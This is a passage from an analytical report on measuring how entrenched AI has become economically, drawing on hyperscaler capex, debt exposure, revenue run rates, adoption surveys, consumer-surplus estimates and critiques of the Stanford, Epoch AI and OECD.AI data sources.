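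The analysis leaves out finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases, because signing one involves little cash. That is sensible for comparing money in and money out, but an entrenchment index should count what companies have promised to pay as well as what they have paid. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* uses a broader measure that includes new finance leases. By that measure, the five companies spent nearly $500 billion in 2025 and would spend $770 billion in 2026 if the trend held. They will probably exceed that, since the four companies other than Oracle already plan to spend at least $720 billion in total, and Oracle spent $28.5 billion in a single quarter.

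### What the third quarter of 2026 showed

Epoch AI also projected a crossing for each company, so readers can check the trend against later results. The latest figures cover the three months to September, or to August for Oracle.

| Company | Crossing on Epoch AI's trend | Free cash flow in the latest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already past | −$5.4 billion |
| Amazon | Around mid-2026 | Negative |
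| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | Positive |

Four of the five companies spent more cash than they generated. Meta, whose figure comes from EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026), reached that point a year earlier than its trend implied. Alphabet, whose free cash flow had also been negative in the second quarter, reached it three quarters early. Amazon's own release gives a figure only for the past twelve months, when free cash flow was −$42.4 billion.

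The deficits at Oracle, Alphabet and Meta add up to about $16.6 billion. The five companies' combined free cash flow turned negative in the projected quarter if those deficits plus Amazon's exceeded Microsoft's surplus. Over a full year, the four companies other than Oracle still had combined free cash flow of $62.4 billion, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier.

Alphabet's early crossing was partly due to timing. Changes in items such as unpaid customer bills, taxes and stocks of unsold chips took $17.4 billion of its cash in the quarter, according to Rijo. Without them, it would have had a surplus of about $8 billion. But the timing of its receipts doesn't explain the 114% rise in its capex over a year, far faster than the group's 70% trend. Epoch AI's projection has held up well and was, if anything, too conservative for individual companies.

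The companies have not yet given figures for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will likely spend a combined trillion dollars, unless the industry slows itself down. That would be a record, about 37% above the middle of their 2026 range, but growth would be much slower than in 2026. Another year of 70% growth would bring the total to roughly $1.24 trillion. If cash flow kept growing at 23%, capex would still grow faster, but by a much smaller margin than before.

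### How much of the spending depends on frontier AI

Capex is not a good measure of the cost of a frontier halt, because companies build data centres for many purposes besides training frontier models. The same buildings serve search, advertising and cloud customers who store files or run websites. By Fitzgerald's figures, about $51 billion of Amazon's $79 billion of capex in the third quarter went on its cloud business, much of which has nothing to do with frontier models.

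OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI, in a study it describes as more tentative than its usual data, estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, at the end of 2025, out of 12 to 16 million operating worldwide. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used between 20% and 30% of the total. Google and Meta owned another third or so, but perhaps only half of that went to their frontier laboratories. Google says that about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud division, and Meta uses many of its chips to select the posts and advertisements people see.

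A halt to frontier AI development would idle only part of the computing power that frontier developers use, because they also use their chips to serve existing models, which a halt would allow. In a hypothetical case where these developers use 45% of AI computing power, half of it for research and training, about 22% of the total would lose its current use. The owners could then offer those chips to other customers.

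It is uncertain whether they would find any. Oracle's experience is encouraging. In the quarter to August, it renewed or resold every expiring contract for its graphics chips for 20% more than the old price, although most of the chips were at least four years old, and 97.9% of its chips were in use. But Oracle got those prices while frontier developers were bidding for all the chips they could get. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause of a rise of about 30% in chip rental prices during 2026. If training stopped, some of that demand would disappear, and the prices of old and new chips would fall.

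Capex could also understate how quickly frontier entrenchment grows. OpenAI has been quadrupling its computing power each year, while the world total has tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the total and kept growing at that relative pace, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. If capex rose by 37% in a year while the frontier developers' share of its use went from 40% to 60%, the part of capex that serves frontier AI would roughly double, but an index that tracked only total spending would rise by just 37%.

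The loss from an order to withdraw AI would depend largely on how the order defined AI. Meta could keep using its chips to choose advertisements if the order covered only chatbots and agents, but if it covered every large machine-learning model, the loss would extend to businesses that existed long before ChatGPT.

The hyperscalers' accounts also omit the 29% of computing power that other organisations own, including xAI's. As ownership becomes more concentrated, a government has fewer companies to inspect, but each has more to lose and more money to spend on opposing it.

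### Deep commitment or a fragile boom

Alphabet spent 40.3% of its revenue on capex in the third quarter, up from 23.4% a year earlier. A rise like this has two plausible interpretations, with opposite implications for a halt.

On one interpretation, companies are spending ahead of revenue because they are confident of demand, and the gap measures how committed they are. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, calls AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and has told investors the company can fund its plan. The prices of Oracle's old chips give this interpretation some support, and so do the backlogs, because customers have already promised to pay for much of the capacity. A company can also be profitable while its free cash flow is negative, because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its working life. Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the same quarter that it spent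 more cash than it took in. Profitable companies with obligations stretching past 2031 have the money for a long political fight and would have good reason to start one.

The other interpretation is that the boom depends on investors' continued goodwill. A company that pays for construction with new bonds and shares, rather than its own cash flow, cannot ignore a bad week on the stock market. Alphabet's shares fell 12.64% the day after its third-quarter results, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). Some of the promised revenue is also not fully independent, since Alphabet's backlog includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture that Google partly owns. A customer that must raise money every year to pay its cloud bill can keep its promises only while investors are willing to fund it.

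If the fragile interpretation is right, high capex overstates entrenchment, because losses that a crash would cause anyway do not count towards the cost of a halt. The data centre in the earlier example is worth $9 billion if development continues and $6 billion if it can run only existing models. If there is an even chance that a crash will soon cut the $9 billion to $7 billion, the data centre's expected value without a halt is $8 billion, so a halt costs $2 billion instead of $3 billion. After the crash, a halt would cost only $1 billion.

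A crash would probably also weaken the lobbying against a halt, which could make one easier to pass into law. But the hardware would remain, and bankrupt owners would sell chips cheaply. Developers who could never have afforded a large training run might then be able to, which could make a halt harder to enforce.

Capex alone cannot distinguish between the two interpretations, because it looks the same under both until the money stops. Three other series would help: rental prices for old chips, the share of capex that companies cover from their own cash flow, and the share of each backlog owed by customers who depend on raising new money. In late 2026, rental prices for old chips are holding up, which suggests real demand, but companies' own cash flow covers a shrinking share of capex. The index should treat high capex as evidence of commitment only while those rental prices hold up, and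 should show the gap between capex and cash flow next to it as a warning that the score could fall suddenly.

### When a company's loss becomes a public one

Borrowing also matters because it spreads the losses from a halt to people who never invested in AI. In December 2025 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. In 2026 the Bank expected hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds that year, more than double the 2025 amount and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

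Guarantees affect how the losses could spread. Alphabet has promised $98.5 billion of support for other companies' data centres and power equipment, including paying the bills if tenants don't. Suppose a developer rents one of these data centres to train new models, and a halt leaves the developer unable to pay the rent. The building belongs to a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to own the project and borrow against it. Alphabet covers the rent, so the vehicle's lenders get their money and Alphabet's shareholders take the loss. If there is no guarantor, or the guarantor is also in trouble, the lenders take the loss and may lend less to other businesses.

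The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) calls this kind of financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and concludes that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to another. It warns that in a severe shock, investors who lost money on AI shares might also have to sell government bonds. That would raise governments' borrowing costs when rising public debt has already reduced their capacity to respond. A finance minister with no sympathy for the AI companies might therefore still oppose a halt.

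The Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' total debts and commitments at just over $4 trillion. The figure covers debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026), and it includes a sixth company, SpaceX, which owns xAI. Faisal notes in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026) that the figure is not a loss. In return for much of the money, companies will receive chips, buildings and electricity, which would lose only part of their value in a halt.

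So far, most of the feared harm has not happened. Companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week of November 2026, but prices later partly recovered, and the Bank found limited effects on other markets. The Bank also thinks that AI investment may be raising interest rates worldwide by competing for savings. If so, a halt would make borrowing cheaper for households, governments and other businesses, and an estimate of the halt's cost should subtract that benefit.

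Debt also makes the fragile interpretation more worrying, because the more the industry borrows, the more likely a crash becomes and the more damage it would do to everyone else. The fear of causing a crash is a strong argument against ordering a halt. If one happened anyway, lenders and data-centre owners might need public money to survive, and a government that provided it could demand limits on training in return.

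## Lagging signals: revenue, use and integration

Data centres create dependence only once people rely on the AI they run. Three kinds of public data measure this reliance after it has formed: revenue (what customers pay for AI), use (how many people and organisations have adopted it) and integration (what would stop working without it). Integration is the closest measure of the disruption that withdrawing AI would cause, but public data on it are scarce. Revenue figures are published often and look precise, but they are the weakest measure of dependence.

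### Revenue

Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That was nine times the $9 billion that Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives for the end of 2025. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Landymore's *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI had earlier indicated $70 billion for September, then told investors in October that the figure was $20 billion lower, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026).

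These figures are run rates, which project a short recent period over a whole year. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, gives Anthropic's formula:

run rate = 13 × (usage fees over the last 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription fees)

A customer who spends $100 million on a single project in those 28 days therefore adds $1.3 billion to the run rate, even if they never buy anything again. Anthropic warns that holidays can move the figure and that its growth will slow, possibly sharply. OpenAI also adds subscription income to a projection of usage, but the two companies may project usage differently, so their run rates are only roughly comparable.

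Recorded revenue is lower than the run rate. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $68 billion a year. Most of the $13 billion gap between that and the run rate appeared in October, when the run rate rose by about $10 billion, so the gap mainly reflects growth. OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter was $10 billion, or $40 billion a year, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, and even this quarterly figure comes from an unnamed source. An index should use recorded revenue where it can, even though it arrives later.

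Accounting choices also affect the totals. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company that keeps $20. One developer might record the full $100 (gross revenue) and another only the $80 it receives (net revenue). Futurum Group says Anthropic reports gross revenue, which makes it look larger next to companies that report net.

Deals between developers and their suppliers can also inflate reported revenue. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to the investment firm InterCapital. If Amazon invested $5 billion and Anthropic spent it all on Amazon's cloud, Amazon would report $5 billion of cloud revenue although no outside customer had paid anything. Ehsan observes that this makes it hard to tell how much of the cloud demand would exist without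 the investment. Anthropic's own revenue is open to the same doubt only where its investors also buy its models, and the data firm PitchBook (2026) describes Amazon and Google as both its largest shareholders and its "largest revenue counterparties".

Revenue along the supply chain overlaps, just as the commitments in company accounts do. If a law firm pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic passes $60 of it to Amazon for computing power, the two suppliers report $160 in combined revenue, although the law firm spent only $100. The index should include only what final users pay.

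Even accurate revenue figures measure dependence only loosely, partly because they miss people who use AI for free. When a customer moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, both companies' revenue changes but dependence on AI does not, so the index should track the industry's total revenue. OpenAI says its advertising business is growing rapidly, but advertisers pay for users' attention, so advertising revenue is a poor measure of what users would lose without AI.

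The number of large customers adds some information, because revenue spread across many buyers depends less on any one of them. By September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, up from just over 950 a year earlier. But usage fees can fall as fast as they rose, since many customers can cut back without cancelling.

Revenue also differs from what suppliers would lose in a withdrawal, because they would save some of the cost of running their models. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter after spending $5 billion on short-term computing power, as Rijo reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). That loss includes research on future models, so the existing ones may still be profitable. But Anthropic could not save all its running costs. EconoTimes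 reports that about $70.7 billion of its commitments, mostly for computing, fall due in the twelve months after September, slightly more than its annualised third-quarter revenue. Some of its contracts require payment whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic would therefore lose the income but still owe many of the payments, and if it could not make them, its own suppliers would bear part of the loss.

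### Use, and why the surveys disagree

In McKinsey's annual global survey, 88% of respondents in 2025 said their organisation used AI in at least one business function, up from 78% in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Census Bureau figures show that about a quarter of US businesses used AI in late 2026, and Gallup found that 16% of US employees used it at work every day in the third quarter of that year. These figures can all be right because they measure different things.

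| Survey | Unit counted | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, 2025 | Respondents worldwide, each describing their own organisation | AI in at least one business function | 88% |
| US Census Bureau, late 2026 | US businesses | The business uses AI | About 25% |
| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | US employees | Use at work every day | 16% |
| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | US employees | Use at work at least a few times a year | 53% |

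Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on whether they count businesses or employees, and on which businesses they include. In a hypothetical economy, 90 small businesses have five employees each and ten large ones have 500 each. Eighteen of the small businesses and nine of the large ones use AI, and one in five employees at those 27 businesses uses it daily. A survey of large businesses would find 90% adoption, a count of all businesses would find 27%, and a survey of employees would find that about 17% use AI every day. These results resemble the real ones, even though everyone in the example answered correctly.

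Most businesses are small, and a count of businesses gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. McKinsey's respondents describe whole organisations, so a company with 50,000 employees counts as a user if a single department has adopted AI. Neither figure measures how many people use it. Gallup's results come closer, but they depend heavily on how often someone must use AI to count as a user, since more than three times as many employees use it a few times a year as use it daily.

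The Census series may also not be comparable over time, because the Bureau appears to have widened its main question in late 2025, from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function. A bakery that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could truthfully have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. If the question did change, part of the rise between 2025 and 2026 comes from the wording. Anyone building an index should compare the two questionnaires and start a new series at the change, unless the Bureau asked both questions for a while, in which case the two series could be joined. As a hypothetical example, if 10% of businesses answered yes to the old question and 16% to the new one in the same month, the builder could multiply the earlier results by 1.6, assuming the ratio had always been the same.

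Estimates of how many individuals use AI also vary. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which 56% of US adults used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other media) in late 2025. Stanford HAI's ranking of countries uses a different measure, which puts the United States at 28.3%. An index that switched from the higher series to the lower one would show adoption falling by about half, even if actual use had not changed.

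Asking the same question in the same words over time tracks change better than any of these comparisons. Gallup's share of daily users is the most promising measure, because daily use is closer to a habit than occasional use is. It was 12% in the figures that Brynjolfsson and colleagues consulted in March 2026 and had risen by four percentage points by the third quarter.

### What would stop working

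Some evidence on integration is already in public surveys, but the rest would take more work to collect.

| Measure | Where evidence could come from |
|---|---|
| Scaled use of AI agents | McKinsey's yearly survey |
| Share of work that AI supports | Surveys in which workers estimate their own use |
| Availability of substitutes | Indirect evidence from surveys of which AI products people use |
| Loss of skills | Studies of workers who lose access during outages |
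| Time to revert | Outage records, or drills in which organisations switch AI off |

An AI agent carries out a multi-step task with little supervision, such as handling a customer's refund from the first complaint to the payment. A company that hands such a process to agents may no longer have staff who can do it, so scaled use of agents is a better sign of dependence than access to a chatbot. McKinsey's 2025 survey, which separates scaled use from experiments and pilots, found that in nearly every business function, fewer than 10% of respondents reported scaled use of agents. Even in information technology, about two-thirds had no agents. Technology companies were further ahead, with 24% reporting scaled use in software engineering. Although 88% of organisations in the survey used AI, very few had built agents deeply into their work. Agents have become much more capable since then, so the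 2025 figures probably understate current use.

The share of work that AI supports is harder to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked AI users to estimate it for the past week. The average answer was about 20% and the median 10%, and 12% of users put it above half. They counted a task as supported if completing it directly involved generative AI, so a report that AI had checked for spelling would qualify. They also cite an estimate that AI supports between 1% and 7% of work hours. That is much lower, partly because it measures hours spent with AI, whereas a task can count as supported after a few minutes' help.

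Productivity studies give a rough idea of how withdrawing AI would affect that work. Stanford HAI cites gains from AI of 14–15% in customer support, 26% in software development and 50% in marketing output. If workers simply returned to their old pace, output would fall by about 12–13%, 21% and 33% respectively. These figures cannot represent the whole economy, because researchers chose tasks whose results are easy to measure, and the gains are smaller in work that needs deeper reasoning.

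Workers might not return to their old pace, however. *The Economics of Generative AI* reports on occasional outages of an AI system that suggested answers to customer-support staff. During the outages, staff who had been using the system still outperformed colleagues who never had, which suggests that they had learnt from it. This does not measure how much withdrawing the system would hurt performance. That would require comparing the same workers with and without it. Outages also end quickly, and these staff could still answer questions themselves.

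Reverting to work without AI could be harder after a long period of reliance. Stanford HAI notes recent evidence that heavy use of AI may slow the development of skills. It also reports that employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024. If AI is the cause, companies are training fewer people who could later do the work without it. Reverting would then take longer, but companies might not notice until today's experienced developers retired. An annual drill that recorded how long each service took to recover without AI would reveal this sooner than a survey of adoption.

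Substitutes are easier to find for a single AI product than for AI as a whole. The users Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed had 2.6 AI products on average, and those with more products did not value AI significantly more once the researchers controlled for other differences. They take this as a possible sign that most users could replace one chatbot with another. Withdrawing every developer's products would remove all of these substitutes, and people would have to fall back on search engines, older software or each other.

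Armed forces and operators of power grids and other infrastructure disclose little about how they use AI, partly for security reasons. A public index would therefore understate how disruptive it would be to withdraw AI, and would be most likely to miss the systems that are most dangerous to switch off suddenly.

### How much people want in return for giving up AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoided many of these problems by asking users what they would accept to give up AI. They ran online experiments with US adults who already used it, 1,491 in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026, after discarding unreliable responses. (Stanford HAI gives the samples as 1,400 and 2,000.) They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for one sum chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and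 $500.

A single yes or no doesn't reveal anyone's exact price, but many answers together show how acceptance rises with the offer. The researchers fitted this curve, where p is the offer in dollars:

share who accept = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln p))

The data determine α and β. The median valuation is the offer that half of users would accept, which equals e^(−α/β). To find the average, the researchers calculated the share who would refuse each offer and took the area under that curve from $0 to $500. They then estimated consumer surplus, the value that people get from a product beyond what they pay for it:

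annual consumer surplus = average monthly valuation × number of users × 12

For March 2026 this gives $124.50 × 115.3 million × 12, or about $172 billion. The 2025 survey's average of $98 and 98.8 million users give a total of $116 billion. Stanford HAI's report puts that earlier total at $112 billion, but the paper's figure of $116 billion matches its formula. In a presentation, Collis, one of the paper's authors, estimated $97 billion for 2024. The newest survey, from July 2026, puts the total at $183 billion, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*.

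Valuations are very unevenly distributed. In March 2026 the median was only about $11.40 a month, up from $3.40 in the earlier survey (the paper gives $2.27 in some places). A rough reconstruction from the average and the median, not one of the paper's results, suggests that about 30% of users would refuse $100 a month, and that the amounts they want beyond the first $100 make up around 70% of the average.

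The average better measures disrupted operations because it reflects everyone's losses, while the median is more useful for judging political resistance. Since 56% of adults used generative AI, only about 28% of adults would want more than $11.40 a month to give it up. Most people would lose little as consumers, but a minority would lose a great deal and have good reason to fight a withdrawal. Regular users are the most likely to be in that minority. Their median valuation was $36.90 a month higher than that of infrequent users, a much larger difference than the $9.10 associated with using AI for work.

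This comes close to directly measuring what consumers would lose in a withdrawal. The question covers all AI tools at once, so respondents cannot assume that another chatbot will fill the gap. Their answers are also net of what they pay, as the index requires, because someone who would save a $20 subscription will consider that saving when deciding whether to accept an offer. Revenue alone would miss most of the loss, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues put worldwide consumer revenue from these tools at only about $14.2 billion in 2025.

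The total is still uncertain. The offers were hypothetical, and people who take online surveys may be keener on AI than most. The highest offer was $500, and 12% of respondents refused it. If all of them had held out for $1,000, the average would rise by $60 and the total from $172 billion to about $255 billion. Multiplying the monthly loss by 60 also wouldn't give a reliable estimate for the five years of the reference order proposed earlier. A person can put off a difficult spreadsheet for a month but not for a year, so the researchers think the payment for a year could exceed twelve times the monthly one. Over five years, though, people would also learn to manage without AI, which would reduce the loss.

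Each respondent also considered giving up AI while everyone else kept it. A person can lose more that way than if everyone gave it up together, so the total could overstate the loss to users as a group. But the total leaves out most of what employers would lose. An index would have to estimate that separately, for example from the extra cost of having a paralegal check each contract.

The valuations are much less useful for a frontier halt, because users would keep the models they already have, so the $183 billion belongs only in the withdrawal score. Asking people how much money they would accept to go back to last year's models would come closer to measuring a halt, since it would show how much they value recent progress. The latest survey hints that this value is small. Between March and July 2026, the average valuation fell slightly even though developers kept releasing stronger models,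 and all the growth in consumer surplus came from new users. These new users may be lighter users who pull the average down, but if better models were adding much to what consumers would lose in a withdrawal, the average should have risen.

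## What Stanford's AI Index, Epoch AI and OECD.AI can supply

Three providers together cover a good part of the figures that an entrenchment index needs, though no single organisation publishes them all. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) compiles the AI Index, a yearly report on the state of AI, and separately ranks countries in its Global AI Vibrancy Tool. Epoch AI estimates the revenue, costs and computing power of AI companies. OECD.AI is the AI site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 member countries are mostly rich democracies. The site has included an index of national AI policy since February 2026.

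| Feed | How often | Coverage | Earliest data | Terms of use | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's annual report | Yearly | Worldwide, with investment by country and business adoption by region | 2013 for investment, 2017 for adoption | Free to share with credit, but not in altered form | Quid, McKinsey, Epoch AI |
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool | About yearly | 36 countries | 2017 | Public and downloadable | Quid, LinkedIn, GitHub, Epoch AI and others |
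| Epoch AI | Throughout the year | Leading developers, chip owners and large data centres | 2022 for computing costs | Free to reuse with credit | Company statements, press reports, filings, satellite images |
| OECD.AI Index | Yearly | OECD members | First published in 2026 | Free to reuse with credit | OECD.AI's own indicators and new ones |
| OECD.AI live data | Varies by series | About 60 countries | Varies by series | Varies by supplier | Official statistics and private data firms |

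The Vibrancy Tool and the OECD.AI Index are composite scores built for other purposes, so an entrenchment index should not use them as inputs. The individual series behind them are more useful.

### Stanford's annual report

Stanford HAI's annual AI Index report is mostly a compilation. Its economy chapter takes investment figures from the data firm Quid, business adoption figures from McKinsey's survey, and revenue and computing costs from Epoch AI. An index builder can get newer figures directly from McKinsey and Epoch AI, but Quid's database is a commercial product, so the report is most valuable for its investment series.

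Stanford HAI puts worldwide corporate investment in AI at $581.7 billion in 2025, more than double the 2024 total. But $214.4 billion of that went on mergers and acquisitions, which mostly change who owns a company. OpenAI's $6.5 billion purchase of the hardware start-up IO, for example, did not in itself create anything new that a halt could make worthless. Private investment, the money that investors put into AI companies, is the better input for the index. It came to $344.7 billion.

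Private investment is also uneven. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round made up about 12% of the 2025 total, so moving a deal this size from December to January could noticeably change both years' figures. It also overlaps with capex, because start-ups spend some of the money on cloud computing, so an index should not add the two together.

The series leaves out much of China's AI investment. Quid records $131.8 billion of private AI investment there between 2013 and 2025. Stanford HAI notes that Chinese government guidance funds, which invest public money in favoured industries, put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. The periods differ, but state funding may well have exceeded the private total. A government that has invested in AI has an extra reason to oppose a halt, so the omission affects the estimates of both political resistance and asset losses.

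Stanford HAI also divides private investment by purpose. The largest category, at $143.2 billion, covers AI infrastructure, models, research and governance. It is the closest available measure of private money that depends on frontier development. However, it includes both companies that train new models and companies that only host existing ones, which a halt would affect very differently.

A yearly report is also too slow to track revenue. The 2026 edition puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $19 billion early in the year, and by the end of October it was more than four times that.

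The licence on Stanford HAI's report is a smaller obstacle. It is a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone share the report with credit but forbids sharing altered versions. Copyright doesn't normally protect individual facts, so an index could include the investment total for a given year. Publishing a reworked copy of Stanford's whole dataset would be riskier, and the builder should ask permission first.

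### Checking Google's capital spending

The report also contains at least one serious error. Stanford HAI writes that Google reported more than $150 billion of capex in 2025, but Fortune (2026), covering the company's results for that year, puts the figure at $91.4 billion, up from $52.5 billion in 2024. Stanford's number is at least 64% too high, and combining it with the correct 2024 figure would give a growth rate of at least 186% instead of 74%.

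The mistake may come from the chart beside the claim. It shows the capex of five hyperscalers on a scale that reaches $400 billion, far more than any of them spent alone, which suggests that the chart stacks the companies. Someone who read the top of Google's band as Google's own spending would have included the spending of the companies below it. The chart's source is also unclear, because the caption credits Citi Research but the accompanying link leads to Epoch AI.

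The index should therefore take capex directly from company accounts. Alphabet filed its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), on 5 February, five weeks after the end of the year. Filings are free, and companies face legal penalties for misleading investors in them.

### How Epoch AI makes its estimates

Epoch AI has datasets on AI companies, AI chip ownership and large data centres. The datasets differ in how much is reported and how much Epoch AI has to infer.

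Most of the company data come from other sources. Stanford HAI says the revenue figures it takes from Epoch AI come from company statements and established media. It notes that their reliability varies with the source and the accounting, and that readers should treat them as directional rather than precise. The figures cover OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller developers such as xAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Z.ai.

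Stanford's revenue figures can't be used to check Epoch AI's, because they are the same figures. For example, OpenAI made a $20 billion correction to its September run rate. If Epoch AI had taken the uncorrected figure from a press report and Stanford had copied it, three seemingly independent sources would have agreed on a number that was 40% too high. An index that averaged Stanford's series with Epoch AI's would also give revenue twice the weight its builder intended. Checking the figures requires a separate source, such as audited accounts or a survey of what customers pay.

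Epoch AI's company data also divide part of OpenAI's and Anthropic's yearly spending on computing between research and inference (running finished models). This split is the closest public measure of the difference between a frontier halt and a withdrawal, because a halt would end much of the research spending and leave the inference spending in place. But the split leaves out some of the spending, and Google and Meta, which own their chips, have no comparable rental bill to divide.

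Estimating who owns the world's AI chips takes more inference. Manufacturers rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI starts from their sales revenue and estimates of the price and mix of chips. It then assigns the chips to buyers using company disclosures and other reports, and converts different models into a common unit based on their performance. For example, a hypothetical manufacturer that earns $40 billion from AI chips at an average price of $40,000 has sold one million of them. If the average price was really $35,000, it has sold about 1.14 million, or 14% more. Chips that Google designs for its own data centres are harder still to estimate, because there are no sales to outside customers from which to work out a price.

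Epoch AI studies data centres using satellite images, building permits and company statements. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building roughly indicates how much power the chips inside can draw. If a satellite image showed 200 cooling units, each able to remove 1.5 megawatts of heat, the site could support about 300 megawatts, or 270 if a tenth of the units were spares.

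This method works even when a company is secretive, and it can show whether construction is keeping up with an announced schedule, which makes it particularly useful as a leading indicator. But photographs cannot show whether a site's chips are training a new model, answering customers' questions or standing idle. The dataset also concentrates on the largest sites, so its total does not cover all the world's data centres. Adding sites to the dataset will raise the total even if nobody builds anything. An index should therefore track a fixed group of sites or use Epoch AI's estimate of all AI chips, which more plausibly covers the whole market.

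Despite these uncertainties, Epoch AI is the most useful of the three providers for assessing a frontier halt. Its figures are in real units, such as dollars, chips and megawatts, and cover the companies that a halt would affect. They are much less useful for estimating how many people would struggle without AI.

### The Global AI Vibrancy Tool

Stanford's Vibrancy Tool resembles an entrenchment index in that it combines investment, infrastructure and other measures into one score per country, but it is designed to measure vibrancy. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) defines vibrancy as the level of activity, development and impact of AI within a country. This edition ranks 36 countries on 42 indicators in eight groups, which it calls pillars. Four of them cover the economy, infrastructure, education and research, and the other four cover government policy,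 public opinion, diversity and responsible AI.

The calculation has three steps. The first converts each indicator to a scale from 0 to 100, where the lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 100:

indicator score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The second and third are weighted averages:

pillar score = sum of (indicator weight × indicator score) / sum of indicator weights

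vibrancy score = sum of (pillar weight × pillar score) / sum of pillar weights

The first step makes the score unsuitable for measuring entrenchment, because it compares countries only with each other. If three countries invest $10 billion, $30 billion and $110 billion in AI, their scores are 0, 20 and 100. If all three then double their investment, to $20 billion, $60 billion and $220 billion, their scores don't change. The middle country's score is 100 × (60 − 20) / (220 − 20), which is still 20, and the others stay at 0 and 100.

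A country's score can fall while its investment rises. Fattorini and colleagues report private AI investment of $67.2 billion in the United States and $7.8 billion in China in 2023. Stanford's 2026 report gives $285.9 billion and $12.4 billion for 2025. If the lowest country's investment is close to zero, the formula would give the United States 100 in both years, although its investment more than quadrupled. China's score would fall from about 12 to about 4, although its investment rose by 60%. These scores illustrate Stanford's formula and are not taken from the tool.

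The weights are another problem. Four senior members of the AI Index team each chose weights from 0 to 10, and the tool uses the median. An indicator's share of the final score is its weight within its pillar multiplied by the pillar's weight. Private AI investment counts for about 3.6% of the score, internet speed for 3.7%, and having a national AI strategy for 4.4%. These weights may be reasonable for judging how active a country is in AI, but a country could abandon a published strategy in a halt without losing anything. Users can change the weights on the website, but no choice of weights would fix the problem with the scale.

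Several weights also reflect the quality of the data as well as the importance of the subject. The team thought education and responsible AI were relatively important but gave both pillars low weights because the data covered some countries better than others. Three of the 42 indicators, including the share of job advertisements that list AI skills, have a weight of zero for the same reason. This is a sensible way to limit errors in a ranking, but in an entrenchment index it would give more weight to what is easiest to count, such as spending, than to the lost skills and recovery times that determine how much harm withdrawing AI would cause.

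When a country has no figure for an indicator, the tool uses the median of the other countries. For counts and sums of money, this can badly understate a large country's figure, because the median of a group that includes Estonia and Luxembourg is small. China lacked figures for about seven of the 42 indicators in 2023. If an indicator is missing for every country, as semiconductor exports were that year, the tool drops it and shares its weight among the others. An apparent change between two years can therefore come from missing data. Coverage for the United States rose from 62% of indicators in 2017 to 98% in 2023, so its early and late scores do not measure quite the same thing.

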